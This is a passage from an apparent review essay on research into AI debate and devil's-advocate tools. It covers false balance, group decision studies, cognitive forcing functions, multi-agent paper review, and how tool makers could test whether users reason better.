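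Koehler also proposes two tests that a tool's designer could adapt. The first is to show comments in proportion to how common each view is among experts. In a debate, this would give the better-supported side more space, making the contest less equal, and someone would have to decide in advance which side has more support. The second is to tell readers that someone chose the comments because they conflict. A debate tool could easily do this by stating that the program assigned the two sides and that their equal length is no evidence that experts are evenly split.

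### Why debate judges still became more accurate

Judges in several experiments became more accurate after a debate, even though both sides had equal space. This is compatible with the research on false balance, partly because the two sets of studies used different comparisons. Dixon and Clarke compared a balanced article with several alternatives, one of which presented only the accurate side, and an accurate account should leave people better informed than one that also includes the errors. The debate researchers compared debate with an adviser who was wrong half the time, or with the judges' own earlier answers. Si and colleagues found both patterns in a fact-checking experiment, where two-sided explanations were worse than a correct explanation and better than a wrong one.

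The experiments also measured different things. Debate judges decided which answer was right, while Koehler's participants estimated how far experts agreed. Someone could read a debate, correctly conclude that a carbon tax is the cheaper policy, and still get the impression that economists are split on it. To detect this, researchers would need to ask judges a second question after the verdict, such as what share of experts or studies they think supports each side.

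Debate may also reduce accuracy on questions that most people already answer correctly. In the COVID-19 debates, judges gave up 15% of their right answers and corrected 45% of their wrong ones. At those rates, debate raises accuracy only if fewer than about 75% of users start with the right answer. For the debates about unfamiliar technology, the threshold is 77%. In both experiments, judges' initial accuracy was well below these thresholds. People probably hold well-known facts more firmly than the obscure ones in these experiments, which would raise the threshold. But if nearly all of a tool's users already know that vaccines don't cause autism, a debate could still turn more of them away from the right answer than towards it.

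## Studies of reasoning habits and of debate tools in use

To find out whether a debate tool improves its users' reasoning as well as their verdicts, researchers could measure how well users' confidence matches their accuracy on new questions, whether users look for evidence against their own views, how good their written arguments are, and how they perform after they stop using the tool.

Calibration is the easiest of these to score, but users could improve it just by becoming less confident. Someone who is right about 60% of new claims and reports 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which verdicts to doubt. A good test would also check that people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that debate improved judges' confidence scores, but only on claims the judges had just seen debated. Carro and colleagues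 came closer to testing judges on a new question by asking them about a related one, but the eight-point gain there could easily be due to chance.

Researchers can measure the search for contrary evidence by counting queries. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), people researched a controversial topic with either ordinary web search or a conversational search system built on a language model. Those using the conversational system made more queries that favoured their existing views. Adding references to the system made no significant difference, so citations don't seem to make people look for the other side. The experiment didn't include a debate, though, and it recorded only what people did while using the system.

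No debate experiment so far has used the quality of people's written arguments as an outcome. Rahman and colleagues collected written reasons from their judges, but used them to decide whom to keep for the debates. They also suggest that debate "encourages epistemic reasoning", because the debaters relied mostly on evidence. But GPT-4o wrote those speeches, and people who read well-supported speeches may not start arguing that way themselves. The debate experiments also didn't bring people back later to work without the debaters.

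### Structured disagreement among people

Management researchers tested structured disagreement long before AI debate tools existed. In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup attacks a plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, one subgroup recommends a plan and lists its assumptions, a second builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two argue until they agree on a set of assumptions to work from. A two-sided AI debate resembles dialectical inquiry without the final agreement. A tool that gives one answer followed by a critique is closer to devil's advocacy.

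*Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary consensus-seeking. Groups that used either technique made better recommendations than the consensus groups and based them on better assumptions. Dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to work together again.

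Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than advice from an unchallenged expert, but that dialectical inquiry had no clear advantage over such advice. An unchallenged expert's advice is fairly similar to an ordinary AI answer, so this is some reason to think that a single critic may be enough. Elasky and colleagues later found much the same with AI judges, which got most of the benefit of a full debate from one critique.

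These experiments measured the quality of a group's decision, not whether its members reasoned better later. Participants also did the arguing themselves, and building a case against a plan gives people practice that they don't get from reading a finished debate.

In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared how a sincere dissenter and an assigned devil's advocate affected a group's thinking. The sincere dissenter stimulated better thinking, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate actually held the assigned view. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found a similar difference in how groups look for information. Groups usually prefer material that supports their initial choice, and real disagreement among members reduced this preference more than a devil's advocate did.

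This is a problem for tools that tell each model which side to take. When a colleague objects to a plan even though it makes them less popular, the objection is a sign that something may be wrong. A model's objection is no such sign if the model would have argued the opposite under a different instruction. Users who know this may treat its case as a formality, much as a committee might hear out a devil's advocate and then return to its plan.

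The finding may not fully apply to AI debate tools. Human advocates may argue half-heartedly or give up early when they don't believe their case, which could explain part of the difference. A model can argue an assigned side at full length for as many rounds as the program allows, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes conceded. Nemeth and colleagues also studied the thinking that dissent provoked, not accuracy on factual questions. People judging COVID-19 claims did benefit from debaters with assigned sides.

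Prominently telling users that the designer assigned the sides may guard against false balance, but it may also give them a reason not to take the opposing case seriously.

### Multi-persona debates and confirmation bias

*Argumentative Experience* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) came close to making the comparison that the COVID-19 experiment lacked, between a debate and a plain display of evidence for both sides. Forty people aged 18 to 34 explored eight topics in a university laboratory, including whether humans should colonise space and whether schools should ban TikTok. For four topics, they used a search engine that shows side by side extracts from web articles for and against a proposal. For the other four, they read a round-table debate among characters played by GPT-4, each with a profession and a point of view. Participants could add, edit or delete characters and ask for more rounds.

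An eye tracker recorded what participants looked at. From this, the researchers calculated the share of attention that went to opposing views:

opposing share = attention per opposing character ÷ (attention per opposing character + attention per agreeing character)

The researchers adjusted attention for text length, and a share above 0.5 meant that a participant looked more at the views they disagreed with. Participants also rated their position and confidence before and after each topic. To score belief change, the researchers multiplied any movement away from the original position by the participant's average confidence.

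The debate didn't significantly increase attention to opposing views, and it didn't move people further from their initial beliefs than the search engine did. Participants whose questionnaire answers showed a strong general tendency towards confirmation bias usually looked less at opposing content, but this tendency had less effect when they read the debate. The debate was less effective at drawing attention to opposing views among people who knew a topic well. Some of them said they lost interest when later rounds offered nothing of quality.

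With usable data from only 39 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Shi and colleagues also point out that the debates were less dense and easier to read, so people may have needed less time to take in the same argument. Eye tracking can't show whether a reader is weighing an objection or struggling with a sentence.

The belief-change score has a similar weakness as a measure of reasoning. Participants who finish with the same view on abortion may have considered the other side carefully and found it unconvincing. Most of the eight questions also depend partly on values, so the researchers couldn't have checked whether a change of mind was an improvement.

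The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of sourcing because only the search engine provided sources. Shi and colleagues had built a version of the debate that searched Google for evidence, but they dropped the feature because it responded too slowly in a pilot. Some participants later raised concerns about made-up information. A debate with sources might therefore have done better against the search engine, though users would have had to wait longer for responses.

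### AI dissent in group decisions

Groups are a natural place to try an AI devil's advocate, since members often keep doubts to themselves. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports interviews with people who had used one. A junior member said it had made them feel less alone because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But junior members thought its effect on decisions was subtle, and one saw no point in the extra effort if the group would reach the same decision anyway. The paper hypothesizes that a moderate amount of challenge improves decisions and satisfaction, while too much overloads people and puts them off using the system, though the interviews alone can't test this.

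Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, ran a larger experiment using a task with a correct answer. They asked 138 groups of three to discuss three candidates for a university post by text chat and choose the best one. All members knew four of the ten facts about each candidate, and each member privately knew two more. Each member's information favored a different candidate, so a group had to pool its private facts to identify the best one.

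Some groups had no help. In others, GPT-5 followed the chat and intervened when it judged this useful. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for another candidate if the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. Its only information about the candidates was what people wrote in the chat. It wrote to the whole group in one condition and to members privately in the other.

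All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without help (32.6%), compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) in each of the two AI conditions. The difference is significant for each condition (p = 0.022). Groups that received public messages also revealed more of the six private facts about the best candidate, 2.3 on average compared with 1.7 without help, but this was still less than half.

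This is good evidence that an AI can improve a group's decision without giving the answer. It isn't clear how much the devil's advocate contributed, because nearly everyone also received a summary. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with AI help were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain could come from helping people who already leaned the right way to agree. That is nearly the opposite of a devil's advocate's purpose. Córdova and colleagues measured decisions made with the AI present, so the experiment doesn't show whether the groups would have shared more information the next time without it.

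### Making people think before they see the advice

Debate tools can also encourage reasoning by making users commit to an answer first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 online workers. The workers had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals, then choose a replacement with less of it and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures and explained its suggested replacements.

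Some workers saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think, which the researchers call cognitive forcing functions. The first made people answer before seeing the suggestion, then let them revise their answer. The second made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. Another group had no AI.

The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient:

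| What people saw | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI suggestion at once | 8% | 56% |
| A design that made them think | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion right away chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those using the forcing designs. The forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance, but people with no AI still did much better on these questions. On the stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, the reduction wasn't significant (26% against 30%), though people using the forcing designs gave more correct answers.

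Overall accuracy was almost the same with and without the forcing designs. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, these averages imply that when it was right, people using the forcing designs answered about 67% of questions correctly, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. People who had to think first were apparently a little more likely to reject good advice as well as bad.

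Users also rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for the immediate suggestion. They said they trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but those differences weren't significant. Across the experiment, higher trust and liking were associated with worse performance when the AI was wrong. A company that chose the design users preferred could therefore end up with the one that misleads them most.

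Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the forcing designs. When the AI was wrong, the designs raised these people's fully correct answers from 2% to 11%. The rise from 3% to 6% among people who enjoy such thinking less could be due to chance. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, the first from 8% to 29% and the second from 9% to 26%, so whether the first group benefited more depends on the measure. The finding is still a reason for caution about early data from debate tools, because people who choose to read two opposing cases probably enjoy thinking more than average, and what helps them may help others less.

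A tool can easily ask users for an answer before the debate begins, as Rahman and colleagues did. Answering first doesn't guarantee independent judgement, since participants in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues also gave an estimate first and still ended up about as accurate as GPT-4. Buçinca and colleagues distinguish forcing functions, which act at the moment of decision, from training that aims to improve later decisions, and their experiment tested only forcing functions. Some workers must have used AI in the first half of the experiment and had none in the second, but the published analysis doesn't compare their performance with that of people who hadn't used it yet.

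*Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more demanding design in which users do some of the arguing. Four AI characters question the user's starting point, attack the user's reasons, offer alternatives and point out fallacies. In the paper's example, a child wants help persuading their parents to buy a new smartphone. An ordinary chatbot offers a plan for persuading them, while the characters ask what is wrong with the old phone. When the child answers that all their friends have new ones, the characters ask whether that is a good reason.

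This gives the user something to practise, so it seems more likely to produce lasting skills than reading a debate between two models. However, Musi and colleagues present sample conversations with three language models and report no results from users. The characters might teach a child to give better reasons, or the child might give up and use a different chatbot.

### Debate tools as reviewers of research papers

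In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havránek and Iršová (2026) tested debate tools on people who knew the subject very well. They built two tools in which several AI agents debate a research paper before producing a report on it. They expected both to do better than a single model working alone. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to change the analysis to suit the results.

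Researchers judged AI reports on their own economics meta-analyses, 44 in total. For each paper, they ranked three reports by how useful they would be for improving it. One came from a leading model in a single pass, and the other two came from the debate tools, mad-research and paper-workshop. The researchers didn't know which report was which, and all three had the same template and a similar length, so a debate tool couldn't rank higher just by writing more.

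The authors preferred the single-pass report. On average, they ranked it 0.66 places above the one from mad-research (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above the one from paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95). Assuming everyone ranked all three without ties, the average positions were about 1.59 for the single pass, 2.16 for paper-workshop and 2.25 for mad-research. Paper-workshop used roughly 30 times as many tokens (the units of text that language models process) as the single pass, but the authors found its report less useful.

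The AI judges' preferences differed from the authors'. Gemini would have put the paper-workshop report first, so if Havránek and Iršová had relied on it alone, they would have concluded that one of their own debate tools had succeeded. Gemini was the only AI judge whose model family hadn't written any of the reports, so it wasn't favouring its own family's work. The AI judges and the authors disagreed even more about the journals' human referee reports. Authors who remembered theirs usually ranked it first and never last, while three AI judges almost always ranked it last.

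The authors' rankings aren't a perfect standard either. Havránek and Iršová measured how useful a report seemed for a finished paper, not whether its criticisms were correct or whether the paper improved. Authors may prefer comments they can easily act on over an objection that undermines their method. They may also remember a report fondly because the journal later published the paper. But they know their papers better than almost anyone, and the feedback is meant to help them.

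The result is evidence against using debate as a hidden step in writing a report. It is weaker evidence about a tool that shows users the debate, because the authors read only the finished reports and never had to decide between opposing cases. The finding agrees with benchmark tests of models that debate among themselves. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, tested five such methods on nine benchmarks and found that they didn't consistently beat simpler single-model methods, even with more computation.

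### What the makers of debate tools can count

The makers of the consumer tools described earlier don't appear to have published any test of whether their users reason better. They could easily collect other figures, such as how many people use a tool, how often its debates change users' minds, and how satisfied users are, but none of these is a good substitute for such a test.

Usage figures show that people find a tool interesting or convenient. Usage could even rise because the tool makes users worse at thinking of objections, so they need it more often.

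Counting changes of mind can be misleading. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges changed their answer in 164 of 448 consultancies (37%) and 117 of 448 debates (26%), so ranking the two formats by this count would favor consultancy. But the changes after consultancy produced a net loss of six right answers, while those after debate produced a net gain of 31. Bot Bicker's planned ranking of models has the same weakness, as did the audience vote on Project Debater. Vote counts would be more informative on questions with known answers, where a maker could separate corrections from new mistakes.

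People may even report more satisfaction with methods that help them less. In the 1986 experiment, the most satisfied groups produced the weakest recommendations. Buçinca and colleagues describe education research in which students preferred easy, passive teaching and thought they had learned more from it, although they had learned more from demanding, active teaching. Users' reports that a debate tool made them think are therefore weak evidence that it did.

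The maker of a debate tool with a few hundred regular users could test their reasoning directly. For a month, it could give debates to a randomly chosen half and summaries with the same sources to the rest, then ask everyone to judge 20 new claims without the tool. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 65% accuracy, it would need roughly 1,470 verdicts from each group. That is at least 74 people per group, and probably more because one person's verdicts aren't independent. The maker would also have to test the people who had stopped using the tool, because those who got nothing out of the debates would be the most likely to leave.
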